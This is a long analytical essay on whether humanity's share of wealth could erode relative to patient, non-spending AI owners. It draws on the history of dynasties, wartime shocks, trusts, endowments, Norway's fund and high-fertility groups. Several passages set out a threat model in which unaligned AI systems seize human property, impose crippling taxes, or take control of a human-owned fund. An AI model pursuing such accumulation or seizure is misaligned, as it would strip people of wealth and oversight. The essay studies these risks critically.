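Wages also protected people who saved little. *The Preference for Wealth and Inequality*, a working paper on Piketty's theory, models people who want wealth for its own sake, and want it more as they get richer. When the return on wealth exceeds the economy's growth rate, wealth in the model becomes extremely concentrated, but ordinary households still earn high wages as long as labour is scarce.

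Mankiw's arithmetic looks quite different when the family is all of humanity and the other side is an AI that saves.

| What shrinks a family's fortune | Percentage points a year | Effect on humanity's share of wealth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending | 3 | Reduces it, except for the part that pays for other people's work |
| Division among heirs | 2 | None, because the heirs are people |
| Taxes | 2 | None if the money ends up with people who save it, but a loss if it pays for goods that machines make |

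So humanity would lose share more slowly than a typical dynasty does, since at least two of the seven points don't apply to it. But an AI might have almost none of these drains. It has no children to divide its wealth among, never dies and so never owes inheritance tax, and may spend nothing. If an AI started with £100 million alongside the founder in the earlier example and paid the same 2% in tax every year, it would have about £6.7 billion after 105 years, while the founder's eight great-grandchildren would have £292 million between them.

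The fading of dynasties is therefore no reason for comfort. They fade partly because of taxes and large families, which mostly pass wealth from some people to others. They also fade because heirs spend, which supports the erosion argument. But history has no example of an owner who never spends and never passes anything back, as an unaligned AI might.

British landowners came closest to facing a rival like a patient AI, because they bought goods from a thriftier class that reinvested the profits. But they could recover some of their losses by marriage, which would be impossible with a fortune that an AI controls. In 1895, for example, the American railway heiress Consuelo Vanderbilt married the ninth Duke of Marlborough, and her family's money helped to pay for Blenheim Palace.

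## What destroyed large fortunes in the past, and could it happen again?

Spending, inheritance taxes and large families wear fortunes down over generations. War, inflation and confiscation can destroy them in a few years, as they did in much of the rich world between 1914 and 1950. Piketty's prediction, as Trammell summarises it, is that inequality tends to grow until a shock such as a large war reduces it, and then starts growing again. Similar shocks might also interrupt the growth of an AI's share of wealth, but only if they destroyed a larger fraction of its wealth than of people's.

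### Which losses change anyone's share?

Germany went through almost every kind of shock. Its richest 1% owned close to half of all private wealth in 1895 and 27% in 2018, according to Albers, Bartels and Schularick's *Wealth and its Distribution in Germany, 1895-2018* (2022). Nearly all of the fall came between 1914 and 1952. To explain it, they estimated how much each event alone would have changed the top 1%'s share.

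| Event | Private wealth lost | Change in the top 1%'s share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inflation and falling asset prices, 1913–27 | 30% | −2.4 points |
| Falling asset prices, 1927–34 | 25% | −4.9 points |
| Loss of territory after the Second World War | 32% | none |
| Bombing | 17% | −2.2 points |
| Post-war wealth levies | 10% | −3.0 points |

The loss of territory was the largest loss, but it had no effect on the top 1%'s share because the territory included both rich industrial regions and poor farming ones. The levies took less than a third as much but cut the share by three percentage points, because they fell mainly on the rich. The Depression had a large effect on the share because it lowered the value of businesses, which the rich owned.

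If every owner loses the same fraction of their wealth, nobody's share changes. A war that destroyed half of human wealth and half of AI wealth would leave a 99 to 1 ratio between them unchanged.

These are accounting estimates that ignore how the losses affected later saving and investment. For the Second World War, the losses account for 7.8 points of a 10.7-point fall. Albers and colleagues also found that the top 1%'s share followed a similar path in France, Britain, the United States and Sweden. Sweden fought in neither world war, so destruction cannot be the only cause. Albers and colleagues suggest that the countries shared other causes, including the Depression, heavier taxes on capital and, later, wider home ownership.

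### Inflation, levies and revolution

Inflation transfers wealth from people who hold money to people who owe it. Between 1913 and 1927, German savings lost about 85% of their value, businesses and shares 57%, and buildings 20%, while farmland gained 15%. The currency reform of 1948 converted debts and small savings at ten old marks to one new mark. It slightly raised the top 1%'s share of wealth, because savers lower down lost more than the rich did. If people kept much of their wealth in bank deposits and fixed pensions while AI systems held factories and computers, a burst of inflation would make humanity's share fall faster.

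Capital levies, which are one-off taxes on wealth, can be much gentler than their rates suggest. West Germany's main levy took half of a household's net wealth as assessed in 1948, apart from a small allowance. But households could pay in quarterly instalments until 1979, so many could pay from income without selling assets. France's 1945 levy had a top rate of 20% on wealth and 100% on wartime gains. *Taxing Wealth and Enrichment* (2026) calls it fairly successful and puts the total bill at about 12% of a year's national income, which works out at roughly 4% of all private wealth. Households paid mostly between 1946 and 1948, when French prices were rising by about 50% a year, so the real cost was lower. Britain relied more on death duties, and the surname studies described earlier found that rich families declined no faster as those rates rose.

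Japan's richest families lost far more. Moriguchi and Saez (2010), in *Income Concentration in Japan, 1886–2005*, found that the estates of the richest 0.01% of people who died each year shrank by a factor of 140 between 1936 and 1949. Estates in the lower half of the top 1% shrank by a factor of 18. During the war, the government capped dividends, controlled rents and land prices, and raised taxes repeatedly. Prices then rose by 5,300% in four years. Under the American occupation, Japan redistributed farmland and imposed a levy of up to 90% on the largest fortunes. After inflation, the top estates were still smaller in 2005 than in 1936, although output per person had grown tenfold.

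Revolutions took the most. The Bolsheviks abolished private ownership of land in 1917, seized the banks and large industry, and refused to repay the old government's debts, which ruined many French savers. China's Communists redistributed about two-fifths of the country's farmland around 1950 and took over private firms within a few years.

In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that only mass warfare, revolution, the collapse of states and plague have ever sharply reduced inequality. Plague did so by killing workers, which raised the survivors' wages. Under full automation it would not have this effect, because machines could do the missing workers' jobs. War, revolution and collapse could still destroy fortunes, but an AI would not necessarily lose more than people would.

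### What would a yearly risk of loss do?

In the standard case, the AI's wealth grows three percentage points a year faster than people's, and parity comes after 153 years. We can add to this case a 2% chance each year of a shock that destroys half of somebody's wealth.

| Who loses half | AI's average lead in growth | Years to parity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 3.0 points | 153 |
| Everybody | 3.0 points | 153 |
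| Only the AI | 1.6 points | 285 |
| Only people | 4.4 points | 105 |

The dates assume average luck, and with shocks this rare the real ones could differ by decades. Each shock that halves only the AI's wealth delays the decline in humanity's share by ln(2) ÷ 0.03, or about 23 years. Keeping that share steady permanently would take such a shock about every 23 years, far more often than countries have usually confiscated half of any group's wealth.

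The outcome also depends on whether AI systems lose their wealth together or separately. Suppose each system has a 2% chance a year of losing everything. If a single AI holds all AI wealth, it has less than a 5% chance of still owning anything in year 153. If thousands of systems hold the wealth and face the risk independently, about 2% of it disappears each year and the rest keeps compounding, so AI wealth still reaches parity after about 470 years.

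Investors have always faced some risk of this kind, and they tend to underestimate it because they study the markets that survived. Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, collected share prices from 39 countries. Between 1921 and 1996, American shares rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, the most of any country, while the median for the others was 0.8%. Both figures exclude dividends, so total returns were higher. Yet people usually estimate the return on shares from American data, according to NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets*, a summary of an earlier version of the work.

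In Russia after 1917 and China after 1949, the market closed and shareholders lost nearly everything. If shares earn 5% a year in markets that survive, and each market has a 1% chance a year of closing for good, the average return is about 4%. An investor who keeps everything in one such market has only a 22% chance of avoiding a closure over 150 years. Losses can also be severe where markets stay open. LeCompte's *Stocks for the Long Run Internationally* reports a 2020 study of 39 developed countries, which estimated a 12% chance that shares would lose value, after inflation, over thirty years. The estimate for American shares alone was close to zero.

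Equal returns leave each side's share unchanged, so the risk of closure affects humanity's share only if one side spreads its wealth across countries better than the other. People may be at a disadvantage here. Trammell notes that the poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which they cannot move. He advises anyone trying to build a lasting fortune to favour investments that could be moved out of a country hit by a shock or a tax. An AI with no home country could easily follow that advice.

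### Families that came back

Even a large, targeted loss may not last. The best-documented case is the end of slavery in the American South, where enslaved people had made up about half of white Southerners' recorded wealth. Emancipation cancelled all of it without compensation. Society as a whole did not lose this wealth, because it had been the value of the enslaved people's labour, which they now owned themselves.

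*The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2019) used census records to compare white Southern households that were equally rich in 1860 but held different shares of their wealth in slaves. Those with more slaves lost much more by 1870, but by 1900 their sons had caught up with the sons of the other families. This working paper also found that their grandsons had moved ahead in education and jobs by 1940. In the published version (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021), the sons recovered almost entirely and the grandsons only drew level.

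The former slaveholders recovered only relative to other white Southerners. Compared with Northerners who had been equally rich in 1860, Southerners had at least 50% less wealth in 1870. About a quarter of that loss remained among their sons in 1900, and about a tenth among their grandsons in 1940.

Ager and colleagues doubt that inherited skill explains the recovery, because the families they compared had been equally wealthy and sons recovered in towns as well as on plantations. They think connections explain it better, because the sons tended to marry into other slaveholding families that had lost less, and such ties helped them enter new businesses and office jobs. There is direct evidence of the marriages, but it is less certain that they made the sons richer. Former slaveholders also kept most of their land and much of their political influence, which helped them pass laws that kept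 labour cheap.

China's rich lost land, businesses and status, and their children lost access to good schools during the Cultural Revolution. But Alberto Alesina and colleagues found in 2020 that the grandchildren of the pre-revolutionary elite earned about 16% more than others of their generation and had spent more years in school. They attribute this partly to values that parents passed on, such as a belief in hard work. Still, a 16% advantage in income is tiny compared with what a great landlord's family once owned.

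In both countries, families rebuilt through work, schooling and marriage, none of which a government can easily confiscate. Full automation would largely close off work and schooling as ways to recover, including for heirs who squander a fortune. An AI that lost its holdings would keep its skills, which might still be valuable. Its owners or the courts could prevent it from starting again, but if they did not, AI systems would probably recover from a targeted loss more easily than people would.

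### Would the next shock fall on people or on AI?

Trammell and Patel think that AI might make the world stable enough to end the shocks that used to destroy large fortunes. This would let the thriftiest families pull further ahead of other families. It would do less to change the balance of wealth between people and AI, because shocks that hit both equally never affected that balance. Confiscation aimed at AI wealth would affect it, but a stable order might rule that out too.

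Without such an order, AI wealth would be an obvious target. Governments have often aimed their heaviest levies at gains that the public saw as undeserved. France took up to 100% of wartime enrichment, and Germany's levy fell partly on people who had profited when the currency reform wiped out their debts. Many voters would see a fortune built by software in a few decades as similarly undeserved, and the software could not vote against a levy. But most of that fortune would probably belong on paper to companies whose human shareholders would vote, lobby and sue to protect it. Governments might also rely on those companies for much of their revenue.

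People could become the target of confiscation instead. The Nazi state took away Jewish Germans' legal rights, robbed them, and went on to murder most of those who had not escaped. They had owned about 3% of private wealth in what later became West Germany. Confiscation this complete requires victims who have no political protection. Most people have some protection today because states need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, but that need would weaken if machines filled all three roles.

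### Would property rights last between people and far more capable AI?

The erosion argument assumes that nobody takes anything by force, and in 2026 writers on AI still disagreed about whether that is realistic. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that AI systems would have good reason to leave human property alone even if taking it were easy. If a coalition seized it, every AI would see that its own holdings might be next, and investment would suffer. He compares humans to Alaska, where the other 49 states could change the law and take about $1 trillion of wealth that the federal government doesn't own, but do not.

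However, seizing the wealth in Alaska would give all other Americans only about $3,000 each, once. While people still own most of the world's wealth, AI systems would have much more to gain by seizing it, provided they were strong enough. By the time people own 1%, it would hardly be worth the trouble. The dangerous period is therefore when AI systems have become powerful and people still own a great deal.

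Sceptics also doubt that AI systems would see the seizure of human property as a precedent that threatened their own. Young people let the old keep their savings partly because they expect to be old themselves and care about their parents, and neither reason applies to an AI. AI systems might not need violence, since they could vote for taxes on land or energy so high that people could not afford to live. The usual reply is that AI systems would also differ in power, so a weaker one could fear that a stronger one would do the same to it. This reply is strongest if nobody knows which systems will be powerful later and AI systems gain a lot from trading with one another, but it is weak if they can all agree on a clear distinction between human and AI owners.

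The sceptics have some historical support, because states have taken property from one group without deterring others from investing. The United States cancelled slaveholders' claims and remained a safe place for other investors. Japan wiped out most of its largest fortunes, and average incomes then rose sixfold between 1955 and 1973, according to Moriguchi and Saez. But these were one-off measures that followed a lost war, and investors could reasonably expect them not to be repeated. Assadi's argument is stronger against a regime that could seize property at any time.

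Assadi no longer claims in his post that property rights for AI are the *best* approach. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he said he still thinks they are, but that he had not argued for it. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, makes a related legal case, treating basic private-law rights for AI as a foundation that later regulation would need.

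Others think the question may not arise, because AI could change the world so much that ordinary property relations lose all meaning. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* considers this possibility. A contributor to *on owning galaxies*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, agrees that property rights might not survive but thinks the scenario in which they do deserves attention. On this view, misaligned AI would leave people with nothing, and AI devoted to the moral good might redistribute everything, but companies are not trying to build AI devoted to the moral good. AI that follows its developer's instructions could well leave existing ownership in place.

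The contributor's first case leaves out the possibility that unaligned AI systems respect property because they need it themselves. Slow erosion matters only in that scenario. Assadi's proposal makes it more likely, because AI systems that can own property securely have less reason to seize what people own. But secure ownership also makes it harder for governments to take what the AI systems save.

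## Can trusts, endowments and state funds save on people's behalf?

Family fortunes shrink partly because heirs spend them, so founders have long tried to put money out of their heirs' reach. The most common way is a trust, in which the founder gives property to trustees, who legally own it but must manage it for someone else's benefit on terms the founder wrote. Foundations and university endowments do much the same for charitable purposes, and some governments run funds that invest for the whole country. All of these can outlast their founders, and people can spend the money only if the terms allow it, so a fund can keep reinvesting for centuries.

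Trammell calls such arrangements "commitment technology". An older kind was the fee tail, which required each holder of an estate to leave it whole to the next heir. Most Western countries abolished it one to two centuries ago. Trammell expects people to restrict their heirs more often after full automation, and a growing share of income to go to trusts and charities that commit to spending slowly.

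Nobody knows how long such commitments last. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a long-lived institution might have a 0.5% chance of failing each year, roughly the rate at which countries cease to exist. At that rate, 61% of institutions would survive a century and 8% would survive five centuries. An institution may also abandon its founder's plan long before it fails. A commenter on the essay said that many old institutions survived only by changing what they stood for, as the Catholic Church has since the eleventh century.

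### When should a patient fund spend?

Slow giving differs from slow consumption because several givers can pay for the same thing. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) models two givers who fund one shared good, such as schools, and differ only in time preference. If each were buying things for itself, a slightly more patient giver would spend slightly less each year. With a shared good, even a tiny difference in patience can lead the impatient giver to pay for everything until its money runs out, and the patient one to pay for everything afterwards.

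The patient giver keeps its money invested because it thinks the money will do more good later, given how much the impatient giver is already spending on the present. The impatient giver knows that the patient giver's money will arrive eventually, so it spends even faster than it would if both had to fix their plans at the start.

Suppose impatient givers hold 99% of the wealth and have a time preference of 4%, while a patient fund holds 1% and has a time preference of 1%. Both have a curvature of 1. If the patient fund were the only giver, it would spend 1% of its wealth a year. In Trammell's model, it instead spends nothing for about 131 years, behaving during that time like the unaligned AI that never spends. If the two sides start with equal wealth, it spends nothing for 27 years.

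If a law forced the patient fund to pay out 4% a year, like the others, the fund would add only 1% to each year's spending on schools, forever. By its own values, it would do better to give up 99% of its money in exchange for an exemption, because the rest could be left to grow until it paid for all the spending on schools. Trammell proves more generally that as the patient giver's share of the money approaches zero, a compulsory payout becomes nearly as bad for it as confiscation.

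The model has only two givers, a riskless return and no uncertainty about what anybody wants. In it, the impatient giver's money eventually runs out. In reality new donors keep arriving, so a patient fund that waits for the others to finish spending might wait forever. Trammell's assumption that givers differ in patience is easier to accept. He cites a survey of people in the effective altruism movement in which 44% of 377 respondents reported no time preference and 10% reported a rate of 5% a year or more.

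*Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, a forum post from December 2025, objects that recipients could do the waiting themselves. If a donor gave $10 billion to poor people and they invested it at 7%, they would have $8.68 trillion after a century. If they would rather spend it, a foundation that invests the money for them is overruling them. Trammell's paper argues in partial reply that recipients are impatient partly because they may die soon, and that a donor need not copy that impatience. But the objection identifies a real drawback, since a fund preserves humanity's share of wealth only by withholding money from people who want it now.

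*Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* describes how Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, put the idea into practice in 2021 with $1 million. Inside Philanthropy (2021) reports that the goal was $100 million and quotes Trammell, a member of the managing committee, saying that the fund would do most good after a sudden rise in need or a fall in other funding. If the original $1 million earned 5% a year after inflation, nobody spent any of it, and the world's wealth, now roughly $500 trillion, grew by 3% a year, the fund would take about 800 years to reach 1% of the total.

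### Franklin's two hundred years

The best-known real experiment began in 1789, when Benjamin Franklin added a codicil to his will leaving £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend to young married craftsmen. According to Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*, Franklin forecast that Boston's fund would reach £131,000 after a hundred years, and that the managers would then spend £100,000 of it on public works. The remaining £31,000 would grow over another century to £4,061,000, which the city and the state would divide. Both forecasts imply growth of 5% a year.

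The plan went wrong in small ways. Franklin's heirs sued for the money in 1891 and lost, but the suit delayed the first division of the fund. In 1894 the managers paid $329,300 to the city treasurer for a technical school. A court ruled in 1903 that the aldermen among the managers had no authority over the fund, and it appointed replacements the following year. The school opened in 1908, eighteen years after the fund's first century ended.

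Franklin's funds also drifted from their purpose. *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (Yenawine, 1995) found that neither city kept lending to craftsmen as Franklin had instructed. Boston instead lent to more than 7,000 medical students between 1960 and 1990, according to Mental Floss.

At the end of the second century Boston had about $4.5 million and Philadelphia about $2 million, while Franklin had forecast $18 million each. If each city paid out the planned fraction after the first century, Boston's money grew at about 4.3% a year and Philadelphia's at about 3.9%, against the 5% that Franklin expected. That gap of about one percentage point a year left Philadelphia with almost nine-tenths less than the forecast.

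Franklin chose a safe, modest return of 5% a year. Between 1790 and 1990, American output grew by a little over 5% a year in money terms, mostly because of population growth and inflation. Even a fund that earned exactly 5% and never paid anything out would therefore have ended with a smaller share of the economy than it began with.

### Laws against owners that never die

Long before Franklin, governments worried about owners that never die. Medieval English lords collected dues when a landholder died or left an heir under age, but they could not collect them on land that belonged to a monastery, which never died or left an heir. In 1279 Edward I restricted gifts of land to the Church with a statute named after *mortmain*, the "dead hand". The Crown sold licences exempting gifts from the statute, and monasteries went on acquiring land.

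Between 1536 and 1540 Henry VIII closed about 800 religious houses and took their property, much of which the Crown soon sold. Some of the houses had lasted for centuries, but their permanent legal status did not protect them from the state that guaranteed it. The seizure did not change humanity's share of wealth, because the buyers were people too. Losing a patient fund's money to people who spend it would be worse in a world with patient AI owners, because humanity's share could then fall.

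In 1793, revolutionary France abolished the freedom to leave property by will, except for a tenth of the estate where there were direct descendants and a sixth where there were none. Parents could not use that portion to favour one child. One aim, according to Daunton (2021), was to stop noble families from continuing as dynasties. By 1800 property owners had regained some of this freedom, and the portion they could leave by will rose to a quarter.

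Britain limited how long trusts could reinvest their income because of the will of Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797. He directed his trustees to reinvest all the income until the sons and grandsons alive at his death had died, and then to hand the estate to his male descendants. *Winged Riches*, a Times article written 62 years later, put his money at £600,000, apart from his land. At 5% a year, that would have grown to about £12 million by then. The courts upheld the will, but Parliament passed the Accumulations Act in 1800 to stop others copying it. Under the Act, trustees could usually reinvest income for no more than 21 years after the founder's death.

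English Heritage records that managers ran the estate, including land in Grenada, until 1859. Thellusson's family did without most of the income for 62 years, and by most accounts the heirs then received little more than he had left. Historians have blamed lawyers' fees, mediocre management and the low yield of farmland.

Thellusson's will complied with an older limit, the rule against perpetuities. Under common law, a gift in trust was valid only if somebody was certain to gain a definite right to it within 21 years of the death of a person alive when the trust began. Trustees could therefore hold property back for about a century at most. Charities could last forever, though courts could intervene if a charity hoarded unreasonably.

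South Dakota abolished the limit in 1983, other American states followed, and Florida now allows trusts to last 1,000 years. These long-lived trusts, called dynasty trusts, appeal mainly because they avoid tax. A federal exemption, $15 million per person in 2026, lets a family put money into such a trust and pay no estate tax on it at later deaths. Avoiding a 40% tax once every 30 years adds about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth. Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach estimated in 2005 that about $100 billion had moved to the states that abolished the limit.

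Few of these trusts will reinvest all their returns, since most pay something to each generation. Trustees also charge fees, and an annual fee of 1% of assets shrinks a trust as much as spending 1% a year does. After 150 years, that fee leaves the trust 78% smaller than it would otherwise have been.

England relaxed its trust rules in 2009, so new private trusts can last 125 years and accumulate income throughout. Most charities still cannot accumulate income for more than 21 years.

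In one American case, trusts were supposed to compound for 500 years or more. At 4% a year, $1,000 becomes about $330 billion in 500 years. Trammell quotes a 1961 newspaper report of fears that such trusts would "ultimately amount to all the total value of the world". Pennsylvania courts later stopped the accumulation and made trustees pay out the income.

### Endowment rules protect the amount and not the share

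Most modern funds set their own spending limits, but the law sets a minimum payout for American foundations. *Perpetuity or Bust*, by Mintz and Hagle, traces the history of that minimum. In 1969, after complaints about abuses, Congress first required foundations to pay out a fraction of their assets. It set the rate at 6% and cut it to 5% in 1976. The Senate rejected a proposal to close every foundation after 25 years. The payout rate was a political compromise, but legislators also wanted a foundation with fairly safe investments to be able to keep its real value forever. Mintz is the MacArthur Foundation's general counsel, and he and Hagle argue against further legal requirements.

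One calculation for the years 1950 to 1998 compared hypothetical foundations with different payout rates. By 1968 the foundation paying out 5% was giving more money each year than the one paying out 6%, because its assets had grown so much faster. By the same logic, 4% beats 5%, and 0% beats every other rate, if one waits long enough, although the recipients would get nothing in the meantime.

American universities usually spend 4% to 5% of their endowment's average value over the past few years each year. The economist James Tobin wrote in 1974 that trustees are "the guardians of the future against the claims of the present". He meant that a university should be able to do as much for future students as it does for today's. A fund can meet this standard every year while its share of the world's wealth falls towards zero, because the standard concerns only what the fund can buy.

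Norway runs the largest fund of this kind, which invests the state's oil and gas income abroad. It was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026), or about 3.9 million kroner for each Norwegian. The total is equal to $2.35 trillion, and the fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares on average, according to Milliyet's *Norveç Varlık Fonu üçüncü çeyrekte zarar açıkladı* (2026). Under a guideline from 2001, the government may spend only the fund's expected real return, averaged over good and bad years. The government first estimated that return at 4% and has estimated it at 3% since 2017. The fund has earned about 4% a year after inflation and costs.

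A fund that earns 4% and spends 3% grows by 1% a year in real terms, so after a century it is 2.7 times as large. An AI that starts with the same amount, earns the same 4% and spends nothing ends up with 50 times what it started with. The trustees have more than met their goal, yet their fund is about a twentieth the size of the AI's. The spending rule works well among people because the fund keeps pace with others who spend 3%. But the fund falls behind an owner who spends nothing by three percentage points a year, just as a household would.

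Some funds would do better if returns rose sharply. Trammell argues that the 5% minimum payout for foundations would matter little at the high returns he expects after full automation. Foundations would still grow five points a year more slowly than an investor that spent nothing, but the economy would become much larger within a few years, so the gap would have little time to compound. The table compares a fund and an AI that start with equal wealth and earn the same return. It gives the fund's size as a fraction of the AI's when the AI, which spends nothing, has grown a thousandfold.

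| Fund's spending rule | Return of 4% (173 years) | Return of 30% (23 years) | Return of 100% (7 years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% of assets | 0.6% | 50% | 81% |
| 5% of assets | 0.02% | 32% | 71% |
| The whole real return | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A rule that fixes spending as a percentage of assets becomes nearly harmless as returns rise, but a rule that lets trustees spend whatever the fund earns remains harmful. Norway's guideline is of the second kind, because it ties spending to the fund's expected return. If a future finance ministry raised its estimate of that return to 30% and spent that much, the fund would stop growing while the AI's wealth grew a thousandfold in 23 years. Keeping spending at 3% would be easy to defend, because 3% of a fund that grows by 27% a year would soon pay for more than any government now spends, but voters might not accept it.

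A small permanent fund can matter, as the earlier example of a thrifty minority showed, but only if it spends little. If it spends 0.5% a year, its wealth relative to the AI's halves every 139 years. If it spends 3%, that happens every 23 years.

### Could AI managers keep a fund to its plan?

Human trustees are a weak point in any long plan. Boards face appeals for money in every crisis, and they have more freedom than they may realise. Mintz and Hagle cite a 2020 study of the founding documents of the 50 largest American private foundations, which found that boards had considerable room to change how much they spend. MacArthur has promised to spend at least 6% for two years in response to federal cuts, and the Gates Foundation now plans to spend everything within twenty years. These may well be good decisions, but a 300-year plan has to survive decisions like them.

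Trammell thinks AI agents might be much easier to bind to a policy than people are. An AI manager could apply the founder's spending rule every year, charge almost nothing, and have no heirs or career to favour. Such a manager might have saved Thellusson's estate from bad management and kept Boston lending to craftsmen, if craftsmen still wanted the loans. But a rigid manager would also keep following instructions that no longer made sense.

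The harder problem is keeping control of the fund. In 2026 an AI cannot be a trustee, so a bank or trust company would hold the title and run the software. Either that company or the model's developer could replace the model, so a fund protected from spendthrift heirs would still depend on the goals of the next system. If that system were unaligned, people would own the fund legally but not control it. A fund that never pays anybody is especially exposed, because no beneficiary is likely to complain about a missed payment. Small regular payouts would give people a reason to check on the fund, and might be worth the lost growth.

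Dividing powers between different bodies removes some of the danger. Norway's central bank manages the investments, but the parliament decides how much to withdraw. A long-lived human fund could let an AI choose the investments and let people dismiss it but not spend the capital. The Boston court used a similar power in 1904, when it replaced the managers of Franklin's fund and left the capital intact. But judges who can do that can usually also loosen a spending rule, as the Pennsylvania courts did, and a legislature can do more.

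Living voters would be more tempted to spend the fund as it grew. After a century or two, it might hold much of what people still owned, on behalf of beneficiaries who were mostly unborn. Norway's voters have shown restraint for a quarter of a century, but their fund also pays for part of their public services each year. A fund that paid them nothing would have less support.

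## What do high-fertility groups show about shifting shares?

Family fortunes and funds have rarely grown faster than everyone else's wealth for more than a few generations, but some populations have outgrown others for longer. A religious minority whose members have many children, most of whom stay in the group, can grow faster than its neighbours for a century or more without taking anything from them. Such groups are the closest real example of the process described in the erosion argument, although their share of wealth may not rise with their share of the population.

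The Amish, Christian communities in North America who travel by horse and buggy, numbered about 5,000 in 1900, according to Collins's review *Kaufmann's Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* By June 2026 there were 421,200, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026*. Their population has grown about 3.5% a year since 1900, though only 2.5% in the latest year. Amish families average five or more children, and at least 85% of the children join the church as young adults. Few outsiders join.

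In *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel*, Cahaner and Malach (2025) count 1.45 million ultra-Orthodox Jews, or Haredim, up from 750,000 in 2009. There were about nine other Israelis for each Haredi in 2009 and six in 2025, so the ratio fell by about 2.6% a year. Official forecasters expect 6.4 million Haredim in 2065, almost a third of the country, which would mean the ratio keeps falling at the same rate for another forty years.

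### Kaufmann's prediction

The political scientist Eric Kaufmann argued in *Shall the religious inherit the Earth?* (2010) that groups like these would eventually reverse the spread of secularism. He expected the change to come from closed, strict sects, because they have the most children and lose the fewest members. In a MercatorNet interview about the book, he said that such sects have three to four times the birth rate of others in their religion. At the time, ultra-Orthodox Jews were 17% of British Jews but had 75% of British Jewish births.

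He also answered the objection that children leave strict religions. According to Collins, Kaufmann compared these religions to insects that develop resistance to the pesticide DDT. Secular culture first draws away the people most inclined to leave, so those who remain are harder to win over, and they raise the next generation.

The law for wealth ratios also works for populations, with births, deaths and departures in place of returns and spending. There are roughly 850 other Americans for each Amish person. If the Amish keep growing three percentage points a year faster than everyone else, they would equal everyone else in number after ln(850) ÷ 0.03, or about 225 years. For most of that time hardly anyone would notice. The Amish would be about 2% of the population after a century, 10% after 150 years and 32% after 200.

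### Why the projection will probably fail

The projection holds the three-point gap fixed for 225 years, but such gaps tend to close. Haredi women averaged 7.5 children in 2003–05 and 6.5 in 2021–23. Taub Center's *Israel 2025* (2025) forecasts a fall to 4.3, based on women now in their twenties. It also forecasts about 1.7 children for secular women and about 2.3 for religious women outside the Haredi community, so the Haredi share would still rise, but more slowly.

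A narrowing growth gap matters a great deal over two centuries. Suppose the Amish advantage starts at three percentage points a year and halves every fifty years. The ratio of non-Amish to Amish then never falls below about 98 to 1, so the Amish share levels off at about 1% of the population instead of continuing to grow.

A group's growth also depends on how many of its children stay. Five children per couple means 2.5 daughters per mother, and if 85% of them stay, about 2.1 carry on the way of life. If only 40% stayed, just one would, and the community would stop growing despite its large families. Something like this has happened to religious Americans in general. They have more children than other Americans, yet the proportion of Americans who call themselves religious fell from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019, according to survey figures in Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), *Intergenerational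 Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*.

Juniewicz (2022), in *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, found that some of Kaufmann's predictions had come true but many had not, because fertility had fallen sharply among Catholics, Mormons and Muslims. The Amish and similar groups were the main exception to this decline. Kaufmann still holds to the general idea, but in *It still looks like the religious will inherit the earth* he expects secularisation in the United States to continue for decades and level off by mid-century.

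### Must inherited fertility bring growth back?

Researchers also disagree about whether selection for large families will eventually make the world's population grow again, whatever happens to any one sect.

United Nations forecasters assume that a country's fertility, once it has fallen, fluctuates around a fixed long-run level. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, replaced that assumption with a formula that animal breeders use:

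rise in fertility per generation = heritability × (average size of the family a child comes from − average number of children per woman)

The two averages differ because large families produce more of the children. If one woman has no children, another has two and a third has four, the average woman has two. But four of the six children grow up in the largest family, so the average child comes from a family with 3.3 children. Collins and Page assume a standard statistical spread of family sizes, for which the difference is exactly one child. Heritability is the fraction of the variation in family size that genes account for. Estimates from twin and family studies range from 0.2 to 0.4, and Collins and Page chose 0.3. In their model, fertility in countries where birth rates have already fallen therefore rises by about 0.3 children per generation.

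With that change, world fertility at the end of this century is 2.21 children per woman instead of 1.82, and the population in 2100 is 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion. Europe's fertility rises to 2.46.

Arenberg and colleagues reply that inheritance alone guarantees nothing. They divide people into a high-fertility type and a low-fertility type, and let some children switch. If nobody switches from low to high, the whole population eventually shrinks whenever

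fraction of children who stay high-fertility × daughters per high-fertility woman < 1

In one example, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each, 80% of whom are also high-fertility. Low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters each, a quarter of whom become high-fertility. The population still declines, even though mothers' and daughters' fertility are strongly correlated and the high-fertility type is above replacement.

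The two sides disagree about whether the number of children people want can keep falling for reasons unrelated to their parents. Collins and Page explicitly assume that no new shock or fashionable way of life will push fertility down. They argue that people who still have large families do so despite contraception, careers and high incomes, so only a new kind of pressure would stop them. Arenberg and colleagues object that in Collins and Page's model, one generation's fertility depends only on the last generation's. The model therefore implies that fertility has been rising in rich countries, when it has fallen for half a century.

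The record favours Arenberg and colleagues. Fertility was falling in all but two of the 48 mostly poorer countries they examined, and in each of 16 groups within India, including those with the most children. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, found that lifetime birth rates have not rebounded anywhere after falling low. Selection could still be raising fertility, because a larger cultural decline could hide a gain of 0.3 children per generation. One of the heritability paper's two authors conceded in a comment on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, that it was fair to ask whether fertility would return above replacement.

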